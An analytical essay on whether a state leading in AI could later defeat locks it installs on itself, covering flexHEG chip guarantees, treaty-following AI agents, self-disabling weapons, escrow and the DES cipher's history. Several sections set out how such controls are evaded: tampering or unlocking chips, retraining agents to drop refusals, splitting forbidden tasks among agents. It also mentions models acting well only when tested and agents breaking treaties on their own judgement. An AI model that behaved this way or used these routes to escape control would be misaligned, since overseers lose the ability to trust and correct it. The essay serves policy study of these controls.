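# Whether a leading AI state could later disable the safeguards it installed to bind itself

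## Why would a leading AI state bind itself, and why would its rivals doubt the promise?

Several researchers expect that one state may pull far ahead of the others in artificial intelligence, and that its lead could upset the military balance. That state (the leader) has reason to reassure the states that fear what it will do with its lead (its rivals), because a frightened rival may attack before the lead grows. Speeches and treaties are the familiar ways to do this. A newer proposal is for the leader to build technical mechanisms, or locks, into its AI chips, AI systems or weapons to stop itself from using its lead against other states. A lock prevents or penalises an action that its builder has promised not to take. But the leader would keep its engineers, its factories and an AI that continues to improve, so its rivals will ask whether it could one day defeat its own locks.

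Most authors on the subject cast the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The logic does not depend on the names. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that the two could swap roles, or that Russia could stand in China's place. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human ability in every field that matters strategically.)

### How two states can fight a war that both would lose by

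War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of the whole would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states do not simply agree on such a division. Part of his answer is that states hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve, and so misjudge each other. But he also described how war can break out even when both sides know the odds, know what the other wants and know that a deal would be better than war. The deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it, and no authority above states can enforce it. This is a commitment problem. If the weakening side attacks now to stop the other from becoming stronger later, it starts a preventive war. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of general war partly because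 they feared that Russian power would keep growing.

Suppose, for example, that two states will divide a stake of 100 according to their odds of victory at the time. Today the odds are even, and a war would reduce the rival's payoff by 15. If AI will raise the leader's odds to 90 per cent, the rival gets 10 by waiting. It gets 50 minus 15, or 35, by fighting now, so it attacks. It would attack whenever it expected the leader's odds to pass 65 per cent.

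The leader loses by this too. Suppose it would also lose 15 by fighting and end up with 35. It would much rather promise the rival 40 and keep 60, and the rival would rather have 40 than 35. But the rival already knows that once the leader's odds of winning reach 90 per cent, the leader can take 90.

This example is crude because it gives the leader no way to pay the rival now and assumes that the later split will exactly match the odds of winning a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, removes both limits by considering the best offer the rising side could credibly make. Suppose the stake yields 10 a year forever, and both states value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's. The whole stream is then worth 100. The leader can give the rival all of this year's 10. From next year, the leader could get 75 by fighting (90 less its costs of 15), so nobody will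 believe a promise that leaves it with less. That leaves the rival 25, worth 22.5 today. The full offer is therefore worth 32.5 to the rival, which still prefers the 35 it can get by war.

Powell puts the general condition for a breakdown as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the leader and the rival could each secure by fighting, B is the value of everything there is to divide, and δ is the weight that both sides put on the next period. The left side measures the power shift, the change over time in what the leader could win by fighting. The right side is what the two of them save by keeping the peace. The example clears the bar narrowly, by 2.5. Spread the same rise in the leader's odds over eight years, at five points a year, and it comes nowhere near, since the leader can compensate the rival as it goes. A shift has to be both large and fast to cause this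 kind of war.

Other omissions matter more for AI. In the example, the rival is certain that the shift will come, and its attack settles the matter permanently, whereas a real attack on data centres might only delay the shift by a year or two. The rival's losses from war are also set at only 15, which is the most doubtful assumption when both sides have nuclear weapons. If those losses exceeded 40, the rival would wait, even in the simple version.

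In Fearon's account, the rival attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown, not because it expects to be invaded. The leader need not be greedy or hostile for this to happen; it only has to use the bargaining power it will have. Fearon also saw that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, if that removes the rival's reason to attack. In the numerical case, the leader would gain 25 if it could make the rival believe its promise of 40, so it has a selfish reason to bind itself.

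### Could AI shift power that far and that fast?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state could gain an overwhelming lead by using AI to do AI research. They imagine an artificial researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up the field only tenfold, they would fit a decade of progress into a year. The first state to do this might then track submarines through a "transparent ocean", locate every mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The paper calls this a strategic monopoly, though the more common term is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on other states and keep doing so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that some governments would turn to sabotage or attacks on data centres rather than accept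 that prospect. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) share the alarm but start from an assumption made by those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence brings decisive military advantage. They show that this prospect would give rivals a reason to strike first. A rival might launch a limited cyber or conventional attack, gambling that the conflict would not escalate. Because they assume the advantage rather than argue for it, their paper is not evidence that it will come, but it is useful on what the advantage would require. The leap in capability would have to be very sudden, because other states could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

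Sceptics, who now include Fearon, focus their objections on the nuclear requirement. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) will not give any state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such an operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. To them, the leader seems more likely to start such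 a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than a rival does to prevent one.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives a state that alone develops superintelligence a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that he would put it under 10 per cent. In his other essay, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. That action could be a campaign of cyberattacks, so the figure is not a forecast of war. All of these estimates are personal judgements, and the gap between the first two shows how little evidence there is to base them on.

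The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on whether a disarming strike is possible, since they can name countermeasures while the other side relies mostly on hope. But the problem remains because, as Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same volume as Fearon, leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. So a leader may need to reassure its rivals about a power it will never have.

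### Why a promise would carry little weight

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two obstacles, one of which is the commitment problem.

The first obstacle is how much the leader could later gain by breaking its promise. In the numerical case, a leader that has promised the rival 40 gains 30 by breaking its word once its odds reach 90 per cent. Only a penalty that still exceeds 30 after the shift will deter it, and most penalties that states can arrange today would be too weak by then. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country profits. Other states normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage may no longer need them. Sums of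 money that look enormous now could be trivial after a burst of AI-driven growth.

Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot keep them honest, because the one who gets shot will have none. Patell and Guest accept that a dominant state would lose something by ruining its reputation, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but they doubt that this would be enough to restrain it.

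The leader also cannot prove its good faith by spending heavily on gestures. In ordinary bargaining, an expensive gesture can be informative because only a state that means what it says will pay for it. But here, a leader that secretly plans to crush its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than one that plans to leave them alone, so it will pay the same price, wait, and strike when it is ready. The spending therefore doesn't help the rival tell which kind of leader it faces.

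The other obstacle is that governments change their minds. In Fearon's model, the promise fails even though motives stay fixed. Patell and Guest point out that real motives change, because officials leave office, their successors want other things, and people who gain overwhelming power may come to like using it. A rival could be quite sure that today's American president means no harm and still have no idea what the one after next will want. Sincerity therefore does little to make the promise credible, even when the rival can see it. Patell and Guest think that regular diplomacy helps a little, because it keeps the rival up to date on what the leader wants, but private assurances are easy to give, so rivals will discount them.

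All this describes the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the advantage is coming and that the leader would want to exploit it. Rivals will seldom be so sure, since they may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or think they can catch up in a few years. The leader then only needs to lower the rival's fear below the point at which war looks worthwhile, and keep it there until the balance changes again. Partial reassurance is therefore worth having, even though no promise can be perfect.

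### The uses of being bound

If the problem is that the leader will be free to break its word, the leader would benefit from being able to give up some of that freedom. Patell and Guest quote Thomas Schelling, the economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, on the general point: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling was thinking of threats and bargaining, but the point also applies to reassurance. In the numerical case, the leader ends up with 60 if it can bind itself to leave the rival 40, and with a war and 35 if it cannot.

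A commitment device can be soft or hard. A soft device leaves the forbidden act possible but attaches a penalty, such as a forfeited deposit or a ruined reputation. A hard device removes the option, as an invading commander does when he burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. A soft device works only if the penalty outweighs the temptation, and nobody knows how large the temptation will be. A hard device doesn't depend on the size of the temptation, and it also constrains a later government that would willingly accept the penalty.

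Patell and Guest call this kind of hard device a foreclosure guarantee, meaning a step taken now that makes a later hostile act very hard or impossible rather than merely costly. They think it would completely reassure rivals who were confident it was in place. Candidates include tamper-protected processors that sit beside AI chips and enforce limits on their use (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs) and AI systems that refuse orders that would break a treaty. Unlike burning boats, installing such a processor may be reversible, because the state that built it will later have better tools for taking it apart.

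## What would the locks be, and how could their builder get out of them?

The flexHEG is the most detailed of the proposed locks. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025. The flexHEG's designers start from the fact that training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A state that wanted to bind its AI programme could therefore begin with the chips.

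### A second processor beside every AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and some of what happens inside it. The secure enclosure is a tamper-proof casing around both the chip and the processor.

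The guarantee processor can report on the chip or restrict it. It reports by signing a statement with a secret key, for example that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train. Other states can check the signature without learning anything else about the model. The processor restricts the chip by blocking any computation that breaks a set of rules. A rule might cap the computation that goes into a single model, or block a very large training run until several states approve it.

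The rules have to be able to change, because nobody knows what AI will look like in five years. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. Those parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, and an update can also change who must sign the next one. The processor could require a fresh update every three months, for example, and stop the chip if none arrived. The choice of signatories matters as much as the strength of the device. If the leader can sign alone, it doesn't need to defeat the lock, because it can send its own chips a more permissive rule.

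Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts during the attack by wiping the secret keys, and it can also disable the AI chip permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Evidence of tampering may deter an owner who wants to cheat in secret, but it won't stop one who is willing to cheat openly, as a state with a decisive strategic advantage might well be. Petrie and Aarne therefore hold that a credible guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker gets in.

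A leader that attacked the enclosures would lose the chips inside them. A flexHEG could therefore rule out escape from the safeguards rather than just penalize it, but only on the chips that carry it, and the leader would keep everything else.

Deciding what the processor should forbid is harder, because it can count calculations but the rival cares about what they are for. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could test a model's abilities during training and stop if it scored too high. They concede that making such tests robust is a very difficult open problem, since a developer could train the model to do badly on them, and that listing every worrying ability in advance would be hard. Patell and Guest add that an AI with no obviously dangerous abilities could still help with general research, which could lead to a weapon that needs no AI chip. A rule strict enough to prevent this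 might also prevent much of the science that the leader wants AI for.

### Getting round a locked chip

The quickest way out would be a flaw that unlocks many chips at once. Devices of the same design share weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a fault in the guarantee processor's software may be able to exploit it across a whole data centre without opening any of the devices.

The enclosures could also share a weakness. In one version that Petrie and Aarne consider, the device derives its secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the casing, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. Without the key, the chip cannot decrypt software it needs to run. But an attacker who obtained that software once could use it to revive every chip, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. If the manufacturer is a company in the leading state, the government may be able to get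 the software directly from the company.

The designers' main protection would be to publish the guarantee processor's design so that rival states could search it for flaws and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. A device could also carry three processors from different manufacturers and act on their majority vote. This would make a deliberate backdoor much harder to hide, but it would give less protection against an accidental error in the shared instructions, because all three processors would carry it out.

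Opening the enclosures one at a time is slower, since the attacker has to get past each casing before the tamper response destroys the chip. This delay matters more for a lock on training than for a lock on a finished model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a state would have to compromise many chips to develop a powerful model in breach of the rules, but perhaps only one to extract a finished model and run it elsewhere.

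The leader could also corrupt the devices at the factory, before any rival has seen them. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie would put international staff and cameras in the plants and, where feasible, set the machinery so that it could make only the approved design. They would also take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for exhaustive testing. If each device has a probability p of selection and the cheat slips in n doctored ones, the chance of picking at least one of them is

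1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 doctored devices this comes to 63 per cent, for 100 about 10 per cent, and for a single device 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore works best against a state that wants to train a large model in secret and worst against one that only needs to get a finished model out. The odds would be lower if the tests missed any of the doctored devices sampled.

Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a cheat could not arrange to buy its own doctored batch. That should work well against a small buyer, but much less well against a leading state whose companies buy most of the chips, because those companies would receive most of the doctored ones anyway.

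Finally, the leader could use other chips instead of the locked ones. It might make chips without the device in a secret plant, or stockpile chips that the rules allow and join them into one powerful cluster. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably go undetected, but argue that this would not matter much for the most powerful models. Their argument is reasonable as long as those models keep needing enormous clusters.

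### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state could try to lock the behaviour of the AI instead of the chips it runs on. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose this for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without detailed supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order, or its plan for carrying one out, would breach a particular treaty.

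Today's agents often reason in writing before they act. In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent would use this reasoning to check each goal or step for conflicts with the treaty before going ahead, working through the plausible readings of the relevant clause. If the clause was still unclear, the agent could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up for the purpose. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

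These safeguards appeal partly because AI agents without them would make treaties harder to trust. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that an agent built only for loyalty would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without being told to because it judged that its government would benefit, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to.

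They are also concerned about promises to share the benefits of AI. States that have fallen behind may fear that the leader could easily break such a promise as its lead in capability grew and gave it lopsided economic, political or military power. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents could make the promise nearly irrevocable. But the leader would control the agents as well as the benefits, so its growing lead casts doubt on this remedy too. One advantage of benefit-sharing over other commitments is that the recipients would soon notice if deliveries stopped. A breach might go unnoticed for much longer if the treaty instead barred the leader from using agents to automate AI research on its own networks.

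The agents also might not follow the treaty even if the leader wanted them to. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup moot court, an international law competition, earned average to superior marks, and sometimes nearly perfect ones, although judges found their substantive analysis weak. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned language models about customary international law, the models could describe the correct method for identifying it but had not used that method to reach their answers. Models may also behave well only when they detect that they are being tested. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that current agents are probably too brittle for the job, and their proposal is meant for more capable agents, which they expect in the near to medium term.

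A leader that wanted to get out could retrain the agents. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves) can cheaply undo the methods developers often use to make it refuse requests. The leader would have the weights, so its rivals would need to know that the model followed the treaty when they inspected it and that the same model was still running months later. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest routing all the agents through a certified server, which could compare samples of their legal judgements with those of an independent agent.

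Giving the forbidden job to another agent might be easier still. If the treaty covers only certain parts of the government, officials can use an agent in a different department. They could also use a nominally private company or a hidden data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide data centres, which draw a lot of power and attract spies. A wider treaty could cover every agent on a state's territory, but somebody would then have to check them all.

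A government might get what it wanted without disabling the constraint. It could divide a forbidden operation among several agents so that each one's share looked lawful. It could also plant misleading evidence about how states normally interpret the treaty, which the agents may rely on when the text is ambiguous. An agent that favoured its own government's interests might be easy to persuade. States could reduce these risks by writing longer, more precise treaties and limiting the agents to authenticated sources.

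### Weapons that fire only in defence

Patell and Guest look at three more speculative mechanisms, which they say lie far outside what American policymakers would consider today. One would build the lock into the weapons. They take the idea of an "active shield" from the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote in 1987 that defence had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack. A weapon that could sense its surroundings and fire only after an enemy had attacked would be useless for a first strike, which they define as an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

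The locks would reassure a rival only if they covered a large enough part of the leader's arsenal. A leader that kept a substantial unlocked force, or could secretly build one, could attack with that. It might also overpower its rival through cyberattacks or influence operations, which locks on missiles would not prevent.

The conditions for releasing the weapons would also have to be hard to fake or hide. The leader might fake an attack on itself to release the weapons, while a rival might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. This could spoil the negotiations too, because each side has a reason to argue for conditions it privately knows how to fake.

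Patell and Guest think that simpler conditions would be safer. Deciding whether a war has started is a difficult classification problem, whereas a missile that shuts down over a certain territory only has to detect its location. Their example is a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But this missile could not retaliate against the adversary either. The leader would probably accept such a restriction only on weapons it did not need for deterrence, or would insist on a way to lift it in wartime, which brings back the problem of deciding whether a war has started.

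An imperfect lock could still be useful. If the weapons would probably work in defence but probably fail in a surprise attack, the rival has less to fear from waiting.

### Penalties that carry themselves out

With automatic degradation, the leader could still attack, but doing so would trigger damage to its own assets. Patell and Guest give the toy example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres as soon as sensors detect a first strike. The damage could also affect weapons, financial infrastructure or the AI systems themselves, and could be permanent or last for a fixed time.

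This structure has a diplomatic precedent in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Council voted to continue the relief from them. The Council's power to stop the process protected against a mistaken or malicious report. A similar override on a military penalty would give the same protection, but a dominant leader might use it to escape punishment.

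To escape automatic degradation, the leader has to keep the sensors from detecting its attack. With defence-only weapons, it has to make them detect an attack that never happened. Patell and Guest suggest that suppressing a signal is often easier than forging an authenticated one, since jamming may be enough. If so, automatic degradation is the easier lock for its builder to cheat. With radar or seismic sensors, though, a false alarm could be easier to produce than complete silence. The rival, meanwhile, would be tempted to forge an attack so that the leader's own lock cripples the leader. A heavier penalty will make the leader worry more about this, which will make it harder to agree on a penalty large enough to matter.

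The leader could place money or other assets in escrow with a third party, which would refuse to return them if the leader broke its promise. Deciding when to return them is hard, because a leader that planned to attack could wait for the final repayment. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to use AI chips. The leader would house a large number of them in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the assets a fixed time after the leader's AI reaches some threshold, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

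The amount held in escrow is also a problem. In the earlier numerical example, only a penalty above 30 would deter the leader. If AI-driven growth made the whole stake ten times as valuable, the deposit would have to be worth more than 300. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

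A leader strong enough to crush its rival might also take the assets back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone, though it could also threaten the host beforehand.

### Why the locks on nuclear weapons are a limited precedent

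States already lock their nuclear weapons with permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation. Patell and Guest think these links lend some support to the idea that a state can credibly lock a weapon. But they add that the links restrict what an individual can do and leave the military as a whole free to launch.

A government fits permissive action links to keep control of its own weapons, so it wants them to work for as long as the weapons exist. It also controls the authorisation and can launch whenever it decides to, so the links may protect a rival from a launch by a rogue officer, but not from one ordered by a president. A lock meant to reassure a rival, by contrast, would have to work against the government that installed it, at the moment when that government most wanted to be rid of it.

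### The succession problem

Even if a lock works perfectly, the leader could still build a new AI system, chip or weapon without one. This is the succession problem, and it affects every mechanism described so far.

The problem is most acute for AI systems because they help to build their own replacements. Patell and Guest ask what use there is in guaranteeing that one system will not help to attack other states if it can help to develop another that will. A possible answer is for system n to refuse to work on system n+1 unless n+1 carries the same constraint, including the duty to pass it on. If every system did this, the constraint would last through any number of generations.

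But the constraint could be lost at each handover. If each system has a 95 per cent chance of passing it on, and failures are independent, the chance that it survives ten handovers is about 60 per cent. With 99 per cent reliability, it is about 90 per cent. Real failures would probably not be independent, since a sound method might keep working and a flawed one might fail as soon as the systems became too capable for it. Developers cannot yet reliably steer the behaviour of even a single generation.

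The rule also binds only the systems that have it. The leader could develop the next system with human engineers, or with an AI that it had never constrained or had retrained to remove the rule. Relying on human engineers may become less attractive with time. If AI comes to do most of the research, engineers working without it will fall behind, and a refusal by the constrained systems will set the leader back further. An unconstrained AI of similar ability would solve this problem, so the rival would have to be sure that the leader didn't have one.

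The rule could be undesirable even if it worked. Many safety researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and this rule would deliberately prevent some changes. Patell and Guest also warn that a method for locking respect for sovereignty into all future systems could lock in bad or malicious principles just as firmly. Maas and Olasunkanmi also raise the question of continuity between generations of systems, but leave it open. They doubt states would give agents the access and authority to police their successors, and think doing so could be dangerous if the agents were misaligned.

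The leader could escape the locks on chips through ordinary replacement, without breaking open any enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that, once a new generation of chips is launched, the old one stops being useful for frontier development within 2.7 to 3.9 years. They use the figure to work out how soon locked chips could replace unlocked ones, but it applies equally to unlocked chips replacing locked ones. If the leader stopped fitting the device to new chips, the locked ones would lose most of their importance in about three or four years.

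Weapons usually take longer to replace, though AI might shorten the process. Patell and Guest note that the cost of building a second, unlocked arsenal would discourage some cheating. They also suggest, much more speculatively, that any attempt to build unlocked systems could trigger the automatic penalty. The mechanism would then have to detect a secret development programme as well as an attack, which is much harder than detecting an attack alone.

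### Which ways out grow with the leader's AI?

Some of these escapes require abilities the leader lacks today, while others require only a decision to use them. The difference matters to a rival because a more capable AI directly improves the leader's chances of succeeding at the first kind, while the second kind may be available from the day the lock is installed.

| Way out | What the leader needs | Would better AI help? |
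|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw that frees many chips | Skill at attacking software and hardware | Yes |
| Opening enclosures one by one | Laboratory skill and time | Yes, by finding faster methods |
| Deceiving the trigger of a weapon or penalty | The ability to fake or hide an attack | Yes |
| Retaking an escrow by force | Military superiority | Yes |
| Outgrowing an escrow | Rapid economic growth | Yes |
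| Doctoring chips at the factory | A decision in advance and access to production | Mainly with concealment |
| Signing a more permissive rule | Control of enough signatures | No |
| Retraining a treaty-following agent | The model's weights | Hardly, since it is already cheap |
| Using chips or agents outside the lock | A decision and somewhere to run them | Mainly with concealment |
| Building successors without the lock | A decision, money and time | Yes, by speeding up the work |

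The division is not exact. Building an unlocked successor starts with a political decision, but a better AI could cut the development time from years to months, leaving the rival less time to respond. If researchers found a way to make a model's constraints very hard to remove by retraining, a leader would need greater technical ability to remove them than it does now.

Treaty-following AI looks the weakest of the proposals on this test, because the leader could retrain or replace the agents without any technical advance. An escrow is better protected against a change of mind, because another country holds the assets, but it is very vulnerable to growth in the leader's wealth and military power. FlexHEGs are vulnerable to both. But they also give the rival the most ways to detect or prevent an escape, because chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide and several states can share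 control of the rules.

Political ways out are often visible to a rival, which may notice a new chip factory, a refusal to admit inspectors or an arsenal that is growing too fast. But the leader could discover a flaw in the guarantee processor in a laboratory, without satellites or inspectors detecting anything. So even if the two states closed off most of the political routes, the rival would still depend on the leader's AI not having found a technical one.

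### What exists so far

In April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use at high resolution. Such measurements can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but they cannot by themselves stop that work. Petrie and Aarne wanted full systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still thought the technology might need several more years of development.

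Existing products cover parts of the design. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia had released an early version of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it and can certify which software is running. It worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using similar technology to produce signed records of how a model was trained. These tools can support a truthful report, but they cannot force a developer to use the software that produces it. The flexHEG report lists location checks among the device's possible functions. These would let a chip prove roughly where it is or stop it from running elsewhere.

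Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the device directly into all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. They put the full transition at 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time in which older chips would remain useful. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, unlocked chips would drop out of frontier development between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could separate the two more easily. Changing only the chips' built-in software would be faster still, but would rely on whatever physical protection the chips already have.

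The other locks are further off. AI companies already write documents setting out how their models should behave, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Neither amounts to an agent that will reliably refuse its own government. Patell and Guest treat defence-only weapons, automatic degradation and escrow as ideas for a future crisis, and think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up so much sovereignty.

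The secure enclosure has the longest history, because companies have used similar casings for decades to protect the small processors that handle encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard. Engineers would have to adapt such casings to AI chips, which are larger and give off far more heat. Nobody has publicly broken the four devices, though an attack on an older IBM model succeeded. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well the current ones would resist an attack by a state.

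## Have technical locks outlasted the people trying to break them, and what does AI change?

A rival that relied on a lock would want to know its holding probability, the chance that no one has defeated it by a given date. FlexHEGs are too new to have a record. But experts forecast how long two older locks, a cipher and a mathematical puzzle, would last. Outsiders eventually broke both in public, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

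### A cipher with an expected life of 15 years

In the 1970s, the US National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data. IBM supplied one, and in 1977 the Bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The Bureau published the design, so the secrecy of a message depended entirely on its key, a string of 56 bits (binary digits). There are about 72 quadrillion such keys. An attacker who had one message in both plain and encrypted form could try keys until one turned the plain form into the encrypted one. This would take, on average, half of all the possible keys, and each extra bit in the key would have doubled the work.

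Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University argued in 1976 that 56 bits were too few. They thought $20 million would buy a machine of a million chips that could find a key in ten hours on average. The Bureau put the problem to a workshop of computer and chip engineers. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records the machines they considered, including these four:

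| Machine | Cost | Time to try every key | Ready by | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap parallel machine | $4 million | 9 years | 1979 | 70% |
| Twenty faster machines | $13.5 million | 3 months | 1982 | 60% |
| Experimental superconducting circuits | $50 million | 1 day | 1990 | 10% |
| A million chips in parallel | $72 million | 1 day | 1990 | 10–20% |

The workshop's summary gave a cost only for a machine that could break DES in a day, and concluded that nobody could have one running before 1990. But the same engineers estimated that an attacker who could wait three months had a 60 per cent chance of a working machine by 1982. One of them added that the relevant electronics were improving tenfold every four years, so in about eight years a machine like the $4 million one would need only a month. The chance that DES would hold therefore depended on how long the attacker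 could wait, and the headline figure applied only to an attacker who wanted the key within a day. A state trying to defeat its own lock could probably wait for months.

The Bureau held another workshop a month later, on the mathematics of the cipher. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) write in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* that one participant put the cost of a key-finding machine at around $200 million and said nobody would ever build it. Others claimed the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The general response was that the key was still long enough for commercial data, and that anyone who needed more protection could encrypt twice.

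In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, announced that it had built a machine that could crack DES encryption. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the budget at about $210,000, including $130,000 for materials. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part-time. The machine had about 1,500 custom chips and won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours, faster than the average search time of four and a half days.

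The 1976 engineers' price estimates were fairly good, although this result makes them look badly wrong. EFF's machine was about 11 times slower than the $72 million design, and enough copies to match that design's speed would have cost roughly $1.5 million in 1998. If the price of a machine that cost $72 million in 1990 fell tenfold every five years, it would have been about $1.8 million by 1998.

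The critics' price forecast was less accurate. Diffie and Hellman expected the cost of finding one key, with the price of the machine spread over several years of use, to fall from $5,000 to perhaps $50 within ten years. On the same basis, EFF's machine cost about $570 per key 22 years later. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, called the old predictions of falling costs "dead-on", but this one overestimated how quickly the cost would fall.

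*Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the cipher was originally estimated to last 15 years, until about 1992. That estimate was roughly right, since the cryptographer Michael Wiener published plans for a million-dollar key-finding machine in 1993. The cipher's internal design proved remarkably resistant to attack.

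The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was not replaced in time. After 23 years it was still a federal standard, and the American financial industry depended on it almost entirely. Critics had warned in the 1970s that it would be very hard to change once it was in wide use. The National Bureau of Standards had promised to review it every five years, but those reviews did not replace the equipment in every bank. The eventual fix was to run DES three times on each block of data with two or three different keys, which its designers had known was possible from the start.

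Officials were still vouching for such ciphers shortly before EFF's announcement. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the director of the FBI asked the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. The answer was 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. That may have been true of a Cray, but the forecast failed because it assumed that an attacker would use one. EFF's machine, at a fourteenth of the price, would have needed only about three years on average to search for a 64-bit key at the same speed.

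Nobody outside government knows when DES was first broken. It was broken by 1997 at the latest, when a large network of computers found a key after about five months of searching, as NIST recounts, but it may have been broken years earlier. EFF described its own, later machine as the first unclassified hardware for cracking DES. At the 1976 workshop, Diffie had said he worried less about a stranger secretly building such a machine than about the NSA, which could build one through its normal channels. A rival judging the leader's lock couldn't tell whether the leader was already able to break it, just as the public in the 1980s couldn't tell whether the NSA could break DES.

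### A puzzle that should have lasted until 2034

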